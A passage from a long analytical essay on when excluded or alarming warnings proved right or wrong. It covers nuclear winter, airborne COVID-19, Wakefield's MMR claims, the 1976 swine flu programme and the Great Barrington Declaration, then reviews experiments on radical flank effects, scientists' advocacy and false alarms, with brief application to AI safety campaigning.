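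There's no good reason to think Gorbachev was lying, but praise for an American scientist at a summit is partly diplomacy, and politicians looking back tend to explain their decisions by noble motives rather than a shortage of money. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons anyway. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had significantly affected arms reductions in either country.

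Historians disagree somewhat about how much influence the nuclear winter warnings had. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history, concluded that nuclear winter was plausible but did little to shape policy. Paul Rubinson thought it influenced the American debate even though Congress largely ignored it, and he found a stronger effect in the Soviet Union. Dissidents there used the theory against their own government, and the authorities tried one of them, Vladimir Brodsky, for "aggravated hooliganism". Matthias Dörries argued that the dispute did much to shape later research on human-caused climate change.

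The debate over the proposed US missile shield shaped opposition to nuclear winter research. In 1984 a group of physicists and astronomers who supported the shield founded the George C. Marshall Institute. They pressed news organizations to balance critical reports about the shield with favorable ones, and the institute later used the same method against climate science.

### What cost the warning its standing?

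Sagan's publicity campaign made him many enemies, but it doesn't seem to have kept officials from considering the theory. The hearings, official reports and much of the research money came during or after the campaign. Interest faded around 1990, when the Cold War ended and a large nuclear war began to seem unlikely.

The second wave of research gives a rough comparison. From 2007, Robock, Toon and their colleagues published in journals first, with better models and without Sagan's celebrity, though they did call for abolishing nuclear weapons. Their quieter campaign got less attention. Scouras and colleagues found no congressional hearings on the work, and Congress didn't order a new study until the defense act for 2021. The comparison can't isolate the effect of tone, because the later research also concerned a smaller war and came out in a less fearful decade, but it doesn't support the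 idea that restraint would have won Sagan more influence.

Exaggeration hurt the scientists more than publicity did. The claims that went furthest beyond the evidence, including those about extinction, the 100-megaton war and the Kuwait forecast, suffered most. Critics could refute those and let listeners assume that the rest were wrong too. The main claim, that smoke from burning cities could cause famine far from the war, has held up much better, though Los Alamos's result leaves it unsettled.

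Uncertainty would have limited the theory's influence however Sagan had behaved. Nobody can test it safely, and a general who doubts it can always ask for another study. But Sagan could have waited eight weeks for the journal to publish, told *Parade*'s readers that the model had no oceans, and explained what the 100-megaton case assumed. He would probably have kept more of his colleagues' respect, and there's little reason to think he would have lost many readers.

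## When were excluded public health warnings right, and when were they wrong?

Most public health disputes end within a few years because people either fall ill or don't, whereas nobody can safely test the theory of nuclear winter. Four well-known disputes ended differently. Aerosol scientists whom health authorities had brushed aside were right that COVID-19 spreads through the air. Andrew Wakefield, whose warning about a childhood vaccine appeared in a leading journal, was wrong. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. In 2020 the head of America's medical research agency tried to discredit three scientists who thought the response to COVID-19 was too drastic. Because these cases were picked for their different endings, they can show how exclusion works but not how often excluded people turn out to be right.

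### The droplet doctrine

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) began a Twitter post with "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." According to WHO's *FACT CHECK* (2020), the virus traveled mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air, so people should stay a meter apart, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces. WHO's director-general had said in February that the virus was airborne, then corrected himself and apologized for using "the military word".

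The message was based on a doctrine that most infection-control specialists had learned in training. According to this doctrine, particles wider than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimeter), called droplets, fall to the ground within a meter or two, and only smaller ones, called aerosols, can float. So if a disease spread mainly between people close together, specialists concluded that droplets were carrying it.

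Both the droplet and aerosol theories predict that most infections will happen at close range, so that pattern can't show which is right. Aerosols are thickest near the person who breathes them out, just as cigarette smoke is thickest near the smoker. The 5-micron limit for airborne particles was also wrong, because air currents can carry particles of up to about 100 microns well beyond two meters.

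*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the mistake to Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island. For centuries people had wrongly blamed foul air for cholera and malaria. Chapin couldn't teach people to avoid contact with the sick while they still feared "the specter of infected air". In 1910 he argued that since there was no evidence that air carried most common diseases, health officers could discard the idea and concentrate on contact. The doctrine began as a sensible reaction to an old false alarm, but Chapin treated a lack of evidence for airborne spread as evidence against it.

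Later researchers interpreted their results in light of his theory. When the US military reduced crowding in barracks and illness fell, the epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir and his collaborators took this as support for droplet spread, though it fitted airborne spread equally well. In 1962, tuberculosis became the first important natural disease that modern doctors accepted as airborne. They accepted it only after an experiment provided stronger proof than anyone had asked for with droplet spread. For two years, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three a month became infected. None became infected in a second group, whose air had first passed under germ-killing ultraviolet light.

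### A choir rehearsal

On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, rehearsed for two and a half hours. One of them had what seemed to be a cold. *High SARS-CoV-2 Attack Rate Following Exposure at a Choir Practice* (Hamner, Dubbel and colleagues, 2020) reported that 52 of the other 60 became ill and two people died. Tests confirmed 32 of the 52 cases, and the other 20 were probable.

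Hamner's team, from the county health department, pointed out that the singers had sat 6 to 10 inches apart, stacked chairs and shared snacks, so droplets and contaminated surfaces could have spread the virus. It added that singing might have contributed by releasing aerosols. It mostly advised people to keep six feet apart and avoid groups.

Miller, Nazaroff and Jimenez (2021) studied the same evening in *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 by inhalation of respiratory aerosol* and thought droplets and surfaces were unlikely to explain many of the cases. According to the review *Transmission of Respiratory Viral Diseases to Health Care Workers*, they argued that too few singers had been close enough to the sick singer for droplets to hit them, and too few had touched the same objects.

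The team then estimated how much virus the sick singer must have breathed out. Researchers measure this in quanta, where one quantum is the dose that would infect 63% of the people who inhaled it. In the usual formula, the share of people infected is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the average number of quanta each person inhales. An infection rate of 87% requires an n of about 2, and given the length of the rehearsal and the likely ventilation, the singer would have had to emit roughly 970 quanta an hour. This calculation can't prove that aerosols infected the singers, because it assumes they did, so where people sat and what they touched is better evidence.

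The two explanations lead to different advice. Miller and colleagues calculated that clearing the air faster and cutting the rehearsal to one hour would have halved the risk. A choir that followed the droplet doctrine would have spread out its chairs without clearing the air faster or shortening the rehearsal.

More evidence arrived over the next two years. In *COVID-19*, Tellier (2022) reviewed laboratory work in which the virus stayed infectious in floating particles for hours, and a study that recovered live virus from the air of a car whose driver was mildly ill and not coughing. WHO could not have known most of this in March 2020, but it could reasonably have said that nobody knew how much the virus spread through the air. Instead, it told the public that airborne spread was false.

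### The letter from 239 scientists

In July 2020 Lidia Morawska, an air-quality researcher in Australia, and Donald Milton, an American airborne-disease specialist, published an appeal to health authorities, supported by 239 scientists in 32 countries. They wrote that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that people exhale the coronavirus in particles small enough to pose a risk beyond two meters. This was strong language for the time, and although they had good evidence that people exhaled such particles, they had less evidence about what share of infections the particles caused.

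Three days later, WHO replied in a scientific brief that nobody had demonstrated this kind of transmission. A member of its infection-prevention committee told Live Science that most of the signatories were "chemists, engineers, owners of ventilation companies" who lacked a broad understanding of how disease spreads. Many were engineers, but Dyer's *Covid-19*, a news report for the British medical journal *BMJ*, noted that they included physicians and epidemiologists. *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020), from Morawska's university, QUT, also listed virologists. In any case, engineers are at least as qualified as doctors to judge how far a particle floats.

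WHO then changed its position gradually and quietly. It began promoting ventilation in November 2020, though ventilation does little against droplets that fall to the floor. In April 2021 it said aerosols were important but avoided the word "airborne". It first used the word on one page of its website in December 2021, 21 months after the original message. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) dropped the size limit between droplets and aerosols. Morawska and Milton were members of the group that wrote it. Even then, WHO said it wanted more research before changing its infection-control guidance.

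Britain was also slow. Barry Jones, a doctor who campaigned for better protection of health workers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a group of government science advisers had called aerosol spread likely on 14 April 2020, and that the people who wrote the hospital guidance ignored them. In *We coped, but only just*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) concluded that the early guidance was flawed because it failed to consider how much the virus spread by aerosol. It recommended broadening the membership of the body responsible.

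Nobody can say how many people died because of the delay, since masks and open windows would have prevented only some infections, and governments might have ignored better advice. Its effect on particular workplaces is clearer. In June 2020, Quebec's public health director forbade health workers to wear N95 masks, which filter out aerosols, except during a few procedures. In one part of British Columbia, school officials had classroom windows screwed shut after teachers opened them.

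### Who decided what counted as evidence?

*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) gives the fullest account of why the aerosol scientists failed to get a hearing. It uses a theory from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who compared a scientific field to a game in which players compete for prestige and the winners largely decide what counts as good play. He called the players' belief that the game is worth playing *illusio*, and this belief makes the rules seem natural to them.

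Most members of WHO's expert committee were hospital doctors trained in infectious disease and committed to evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks randomized trials above other kinds of research. In June 2020, a WHO official called such trials "the best type of evidence we can wish". But aerosol scientists work with airflow measurements, laboratory experiments and detailed reconstructions of outbreaks, all of which the committee ranked as weak evidence. The committee could truthfully say that it had seen no high-quality evidence of airborne spread, because its definition of quality excluded nearly everything these scientists could produce.

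Committee members were much less strict about their own theory. Several of them published an article that summer saying the evidence favored droplets. As support, they cited one family, one hospital patient around whom air samples had tested negative, and one flight on which nobody caught the virus.

By contrast, Japan's government asked people on 9 March 2020 to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close conversation, while admitting that it lacked the evidence to say how much this would help. The adviser behind the message, working with a mathematician, had found that a small share of patients caused about 80% of later infections, a pattern that suggested spread through shared air. Japan had far fewer cases than Western countries. But it also had strict border controls and a large staff experienced in tracing tuberculosis, and Taiwan did better still, so Japan's low numbers are weak evidence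 of how much this one decision helped.

A reviewer of the article offered a simpler explanation, that infection-control specialists sincerely believed an outdated theory and weren't defending their status. Greenhalgh and colleagues replied that both could be true, since an honest scientist with a lot of prestige invested in a theory will be slower to question it. Their reply is plausible but hard to test, because public documents don't record what committee members privately thought. The worldwide shortage of masks gave officials another reason to prefer the droplet theory, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Greenhalgh and colleagues found that positions hardened after the shortage eased.

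Much of this history comes from the side that prevailed. Greenhalgh had argued publicly for airborne spread before she analyzed its opponents, and she and Morawska are among the 23 people who wrote the history with Jimenez, so their interpretation of motives deserves some caution. But the dates and wording of WHO's statements are on the public record, and an official inquiry has since reached a similar verdict on the British guidance.

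### Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues at the Royal Free Hospital in London. They described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight linked the start of behavioral symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The researchers acknowledged that they had not proved a connection, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

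The paper's evidence was clearly very weak because it had no comparison group. About nine in ten British children received the MMR vaccine, most in their second year, which is also when many parents first notice signs of autism. Thousands of autistic children would therefore have developed symptoms after the vaccine even if it had no effect. *The Lancet* printed a critical commentary by two American vaccine-safety experts in the same issue, so its editors knew about the problem.

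The editors of *The Lancet* still had a reason to publish Wakefield's study. Doctors often discover rare side effects from a few odd cases, and in 1961 a short letter to the journal from an Australian doctor, William McBride, helped expose the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide. (McBride later lost his medical license for falsifying research on another drug, so being right about one warning doesn't guarantee being right about the next.) A journal that rejected every small, alarming study would miss some real dangers. But most of the public heard Wakefield's recommendation without the caveats, and the journal's reputation made it seem far better supported than it was.

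Large studies soon tested whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues published a study of 537,303 children born in Denmark between 1991 and 1998. After adjusting for age and other differences, they found that vaccinated children had 0.92 times the autism risk of unvaccinated ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24. A second Danish study, published in 2019 by Anders Hviid and colleagues, followed 657,461 children and narrowed the interval to between 0.85 and 1.02. It also found no added risk among children who had an autistic sibling. Studies of this kind rule out the epidemic that many parents feared, though they can't rule out an effect on a handful of children.

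Correcting the scientific record took much longer. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported that Wakefield had received money from a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers, and that some of the 12 children were involved in the case. Ten of his co-authors then withdrew the paper's interpretation. *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper in February 2010, after Britain's medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly and had put children through invasive tests without proper ethical approval. The regulator struck him off the medical register that May. In 2011 the *BMJ* called the paper fraudulent because its descriptions of the children didn't match their medical records. Wakefield denied fraud.

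MMR vaccination among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, well below the roughly 95% needed to stop measles from spreading. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. The scare was very probably the main cause, since uptake of other childhood vaccines stayed much steadier over the same years. Newspapers share the blame with Wakefield, because they kept presenting the question as evenly balanced long after the Danish results came out.

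The retraction didn't end Wakefield's influence. He moved to the United States and made films for an audience that saw his punishment as proof of a cover-up. In November 2025, under a health secretary who had long promoted the idea that vaccines cause autism, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence. Excluding Wakefield earlier would have prevented some of the harm, but his dishonesty couldn't have been the justification, because it came to light only years later. In 1998 the case against him was only that 12 children were too few to support what he told the press.

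### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

Wakefield challenged official advice, but in 1976 officials themselves raised the alarm. In February, doctors found a new influenza virus among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic and had infected more than 200 recruits. Few people under 50 had antibodies to it.

*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes how the government reached its decision. David Sencer was the director of the CDC at the time, and Donald Millar ran the program. On 10 March, a committee of outside experts recommended vaccination. One member summed up the mood by saying that anyone who believed in prevention had "no alternative". Another wanted to make the vaccine but store it until the virus appeared again. Sencer recommended vaccinating the whole population, arguing in a memo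 that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the program beside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines.

Vaccination began in October and reached about 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the country, in ten weeks. Doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials stopped the program on 16 December, by which time the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix.

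According to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, the reported risk of the syndrome was 7.6 times higher after the 1976 vaccine. That was about ten extra cases per million people vaccinated, or about 450 among 45 million. Between 3% and 10% of patients die, and about a fifth still can't walk after six months, which suggests roughly 14 to 45 deaths and 90 people with lasting disability. Later studies of other flu vaccines have found no added risk or about one extra case per million.

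Ordering the vaccine was a good bet given what officials knew in March. Suppose they saw only a 2% chance of a pandemic as bad as the one in 1957, which killed about 70,000 Americans by the estimates of the time. The expected loss would be 1,400 deaths. A vaccine that prevented even a tenth of them would save 140 lives on average, several times as many as Guillain-Barré syndrome probably killed, and nobody in March knew about that risk. The order was also urgent, because manufacturers were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilized the eggs used to grow the virus.

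The decision to start injecting people in October is much harder to defend. By then a winter had passed in the southern hemisphere, and health officials had searched for the virus for more than seven months without finding another outbreak. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the affair for the government in 1978, criticized officials for tying the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it, and for never settling what evidence would change their minds. Storing the vaccine was risky, since flu can cross a country in weeks and vaccinating a fifth of Americans took ten weeks. Only one committee member preferred storing it, but the case for doing so grew stronger each month, and Sabin came to support it during the summer.

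Sencer and Millar accepted in 2006 that the decision was open to serious debate, and that turning it into a presidential initiative had made it harder to stop. They still thought overreacting was better than underreacting when lives are at stake. Sencer had an obvious interest in that conclusion, because the next administration had dismissed him over the affair.

The program hurt the government's reputation. An opinion article in the *New York Times* called it a "fiasco" within days of its end, and the name stuck. It is less clear how much trust the false alarm itself destroyed. Before anyone had received a shot, manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits, and a poll in August 1976, after that refusal, found that only about half of Americans intended to get vaccinated. Experiments can separate the effects of a false alarm from those of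 a harmful remedy better than this history can.

### The Great Barrington Declaration

On 4 October 2020 three professors, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, signed a statement against lockdowns at a libertarian research institute in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. These dissenters were objecting to alarm rather than raising it. They proposed "focused protection", which meant sheltering old and frail people while everyone else lived normally and built up immunity by catching the virus.

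Four days later Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert. He called the three "fringe epidemiologists" and wrote that their premises needed "a quick and devastating published take down". The following week he told the *Washington Post* that their view was not mainstream science and was dangerous. The emails became public in December 2021.

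The John Snow Memorandum, a statement by 80 researchers published in *The Lancet* that October, set out serious weaknesses in their proposal. In some regions the vulnerable made up almost a third of the population. Many of them lived with younger relatives or depended on carers, and the declaration gave few details on how to isolate them. Nobody knew how long immunity would last either. People later caught new variants repeatedly, so the lasting herd immunity the plan relied on never developed.

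The plan would also have caused many deaths even if sheltering had worked perfectly. An infection dies out once the immune share of the population passes 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each patient would infect if nobody were immune. With an R of 2.5, that share is 60%. Perhaps 10% of Americans had caught the virus by October 2020, so about 165 million more would have had to catch it. At one death per thousand infections, roughly the rate for people under 65, about 165,000 people would have died. Five weeks after the declaration, Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked. Infections were much less dangerous for people who avoided the virus until they could get vaccinated. The three professors could not have known for certain that this would happen, but several vaccines were already in their final trials.

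The Great Barrington Declaration was right about some other things. The risk of death did rise enormously with age, and long school closures did a lot of harm to children's learning, especially among the poor. Sweden, which kept most schools for younger children open, had some of the lowest excess mortality in Europe from 2020 to 2022. But in 2020 its death rate was much higher than Norway's or Finland's, and many of the dead were care home residents, whom focused protection was supposed to shelter. Collins himself said in 2023 that public health officials like him had attached "infinite value" to stopping the disease and none to the disruption of people's lives.

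The plan was mostly unsound, but some of the complaints behind it were warranted. It was reasonable for Collins to want a published rebuttal, and the John Snow Memorandum was a good one. But he controlled the world's largest medical research budget, and many of the people who might have agreed with the declaration depended on that budget for grants. When he called three tenured professors fringe, junior researchers could easily have taken it as a warning, though nobody has measured how many did.

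Most governments rejected the declaration, though they might well have done so without Collins's help. In the longer run, the email helped its targets a great deal. It gave them proof that a powerful official had wanted to discredit them, and people angry about lockdowns could point to it without defending the plan. In December 2022, journalists with access to Twitter's records reported that the company had limited the reach of Bhattacharya's posts. He and Kulldorff joined a lawsuit that accused the government of pressing social media companies to censor people. The Supreme Court rejected it in June 2024 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that they had the right to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

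In March 2025 the Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the NIH, the job Collins had held. That June, Kulldorff joined the vaccine committee that had recommended the swine flu program in 1976. Donald Trump's election victory and the wider anger about lockdowns explain these appointments better than one email does, but the new administration, at least, had come to treat being called fringe as a qualification.

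### The four cases compared

| Dispute | Who excluded or overruled whom | Means | Evidence at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne COVID-19, 2020–21 | WHO and national infection-control bodies excluded aerosol scientists | Committee membership, a ranking of evidence, a public "fact check" | Good enough for precautions in spring 2020, and much stronger a year later | The dissenters were right, and WHO changed its wording over 21 months |
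| MMR and autism, 1998–2010 | *The Lancet* admitted Wakefield's warning, then excluded it along with Britain's medical regulator | Retraction and loss of his medical registration | Twelve children and no comparison group | The warning was wrong, vaccination fell and measles returned |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Health officials overruled an adviser who wanted to store the vaccine | Ordinary committee advice and a presidential announcement | More than 200 infections at one army base and none elsewhere | No pandemic came, and about 450 extra people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome |
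| Great Barrington Declaration, 2020 | The director of the NIH tried to discredit three professors | A private email, the label "fringe" and published rebuttals | Good on the risks by age, poor on how to shelter the vulnerable | Most governments rejected the plan, and Bhattacharya later became director of the NIH |

Credentials would have been a poor guide in these disputes. The Great Barrington professors came from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, and Wakefield had published in a respected journal, while critics dismissed Morawska's allies as engineers. The number of supporters would have been a worse guide, because 239 people signed the letter on airborne transmission, while hundreds of thousands signed the Great Barrington Declaration, including pranksters using fake names.

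The content of the arguments was a better guide, even early on. In 2020, an outsider could have asked WHO why close-range infection was evidence of droplet spread, or asked the professors how a grandmother who lived with schoolchildren was supposed to avoid the virus. Neither had a good answer. In 1998, an outsider could have asked how many healthy children had received the MMR vaccine. The swine flu program is the exception. Its supporters could have answered most questions well in March 1976, and the mistake was not asking them again in October.

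## What do experiments show about the cost of alarm and of radical allies?

An organization that drops a blunt spokesperson or bans a militant volunteer is guessing how an audience would otherwise have reacted. Historical cases can't test that guess, because nobody can observe how the public would have responded if, for example, Carl Sagan had been calmer in 1983. Experiments can test such guesses on a small scale by showing similar people different versions of a message or protest and comparing their answers. Most of the useful ones are about climate change, animal rights or the weather, and only a few are about AI.

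### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Some defenders of hunger strikes and blockades say radicals make moderates look reasonable, while critics say radicals discredit everyone associated with them. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect. Herbert Haines, who coined the term in 1984, found that white donors gave more money to moderate civil rights organizations as radical ones became prominent, though those donors might have given more anyway.

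Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 Americans on how radical groups affect support for moderate ones. In the second, everyone read about a climate group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held marches and teach-ins, and others that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The researchers separately varied whether the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or end all use of them within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group that lobbied and demonstrated peacefully.

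Support for the moderate group averaged 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwers and 69 among the rest, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The effect was almost exactly the same size in the first experiment, on animal rights. There, radical tactics reduced support for the radicals by about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates.

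The radical aim did not change support for the moderates. The researchers suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what a group does than to its mission statement. This counts against the hope that demanding a worldwide halt to AI will make a transparency law look modest, since the people with the most extreme demands mostly make them in books and essays. A forecast that everyone will die may be harder to ignore than a mission statement, but nobody seems to have tested one in this way.

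*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing the gantries above it. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group.

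The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth was weak. In an earlier report on the survey, Social Change Lab estimated that each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 extra points of support. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, which would explain a gain in support of about 0.02 points, a third of the small rise the survey recorded. The survey also had no control group, because the whole country saw the news, and a United Nations climate conference was taking place at the same time. The researchers replied that if the conference were the cause, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have been associated with support for climate policies, and it was not. That is a reasonable reply, but the same pattern could appear if some people read more about campaign groups that week.

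Feinberg and Willer had earlier reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), written with Chloe Kovacheff. They ran six experiments with a total of 3,399 participants, according to Psyciencia. Extreme actions such as blocking highways and vandalizing property reduced support for the movement in every experiment, and support for its central cause in five of the six. Participants' own politics made little difference. In *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020), Feinberg said that extreme protests against Donald Trump had made people more willing to support him.

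*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the largest experiment, which also found harm. Each person in a representative sample of French citizens saw one of four protests: a march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

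Two smaller projects gave mixed results. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research by Nylund and colleagues on Australian psychology students and a British sample. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used fake newspaper articles about protests over university catering in Britain and fracking in the United States.

| Study | Sample | Effect on the radicals | Effect on moderates | Effect on the wider cause |
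|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | 3,399 people | Less support | Not tested | Less support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 Americans | Less support | Slightly more support | No change found |
| Ostarek and colleagues | 1,415 Britons | Not the focus | Slightly more support | No clear change |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 French citizens | Less support | No gain found | Less support |
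| Nylund's team, in Anthropocene Magazine | 178 Australians and 511 Britons | Less support | Not the focus | No change found |
| Dasch and colleagues | 485 people in the British study and 455 in the American one | Less support in the American study | More support in the British study | Not the focus |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a protest can make people dislike the protesters and prefer a milder group without changing their view of climate policy. The method matters too. Simpson and colleagues had people read about the two groups in quick succession, which they admit favors a contrast between them. *Do Words Matter* (2026) points out that people following the news may see a report of one protest with no moderate group to compare it with.

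The French result is harder to explain away because that experiment also asked about a moderate group and had almost three times as many participants. The benefit to moderates therefore looks small and unreliable. None of the studies found that extreme tactics raised overall support for the cause.

James Ozden, who worked on the Just Stop Oil survey, has a good objection to experiments such as *Feinberg et al., 2020*: every participant reads about the protest, whereas in real life a peaceful march may get no coverage. A disruptive protest could lose some support among the people who see it and still help a neglected cause by reaching far more people. Feinberg himself suggested that a little-known movement might start with more extreme action and become more moderate later. This argument for disruption in AI safety was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because warnings about AI now get so much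 coverage.

### Disruption and violence

*The activist's dilemma* counts a protest as extreme if people see it as highly disruptive, harmful to others, or both, so a highway sit-in and an assault fall in the same category. In the animal rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues, the radical group blocked traffic, covered meat trucks in blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The result doesn't show which of these made the moderates look better. The Just Stop Oil survey concerned a nonviolent campaign, so it provides no evidence that violence helps.

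Studies of real protests find that nonviolent and violent protests have very different effects. Omar Wasow (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted toward the Democrats by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide the election. To help determine whether the violence caused this shift, he used rainfall, which makes riots less likely but has little to do with people's politics.

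A questionnaire also doesn't measure most of the harm that violence does. Participants only read about stones hitting cars, so their answers don't capture the effects of such an attack on the company's employees or on moderates questioned by the police. The attack on Sam Altman's home could have killed someone, and it brought suspicion on peaceful groups. A four-point gain on a survey wouldn't come close to justifying that, even if it were certain. None of these experiments tested a hunger strike.

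Simpson and colleagues expect that moderates would gain more if they openly disowned the radicals, and less if opponents persuaded the public that the two groups were the same, but they tested neither idea. If they are right, PauseAI has a practical as well as a moral reason to keep its distance from illegal protest, and Anton Leicht is right to worry about funders who support both careful organizations and crowds.

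### Scientists who take sides

In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether people stop trusting scientists who recommend a policy, as many scientists fear. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements from a fictional climate scientist. Some statements reported findings or described risks, while others urged action or backed a particular policy. The scientist's credibility stayed high even when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, and fell only when he recommended building more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group didn't differ between the six versions.

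Endorsing a political candidate is much riskier. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read about *Nature* endorsing Joe Biden in 2020, and half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in the journal's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, about six times the size of the radical flank effect. The drop was two to three times larger among those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely than among those who had fully expected one.

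Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. About 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s article, but only about 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement did. The endorsement also lowered their trust in American scientists in general, by roughly 0.15 standard deviations. Biden supporters trusted the journal only slightly more, and neither side changed its mind about the candidates. Zhang measured reactions only within a single survey, so the damage may have faded. He also had everyone in one group read about an endorsement that many of them would otherwise never have heard of.

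Together, the two studies suggest that audiences forgive advocacy more easily than partisanship. An AI researcher who asks for mandatory testing is doing roughly what Kotcher's scientist did, at least while people in both parties want AI to slow down. Funding a candidate's campaign is closer to what *Nature* did. A political committee that supports candidates from both parties may avoid some of the damage, but neither experiment can confirm this.

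### False alarms

Critics who say AI safety advocates have cried wolf assume that people stop listening after a few false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) looked for this effect in casualty records from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. After adjusting for other differences, a rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings, so they doubted that the weather service could save lives just by issuing warnings more or less readily.

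Their study compared places, so unmeasured differences between them could explain part of the result. A later survey by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) also casts doubt on it. The survey covered 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where about three quarters of tornado warnings are false, as they are nationally. People's guesses about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real rate in their county, and the real rate didn't predict whether they said they took shelter. A rate that people don't notice seems unlikely to make them complacent, though they may not do what they say about taking shelter.

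In a more controlled experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants managed the roads of an imaginary town and decided each night whether to pay for salt or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Participants made worse decisions when these false alarms were very common, but also when they were very rare, presumably because a system that seldom gives false alarms misses more frosts. Slightly lowering a moderate false-alarm rate had no significant effect. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, as people then followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

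Warnings of extinction differ from these in important ways. People in the salt experiment saw dozens of forecasts and learned the next morning whether each was right, so they could judge how far to trust the adviser. A warning of a single event gives people no such record. As with predictions of climate collapse, survivors would only ever see the predictions that failed. The right response also differs, because a family that takes shelter for nothing loses half an hour, while halting AI development for nothing could lead to much larger losses.

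Weather research is more relevant to the smaller warnings that come with each new model. If safety groups say that one system will help terrorists build weapons and the next will crash the banks, the public can check those claims within a few years. If a long series of these warnings proved false, people might well become less willing to listen to the next one.

### Numbers, ranges and trust

Organizations often leave out probabilities because they expect uncertainty to make them look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some read that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read that the true figure could be between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, or that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be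 somewhat higher or lower.

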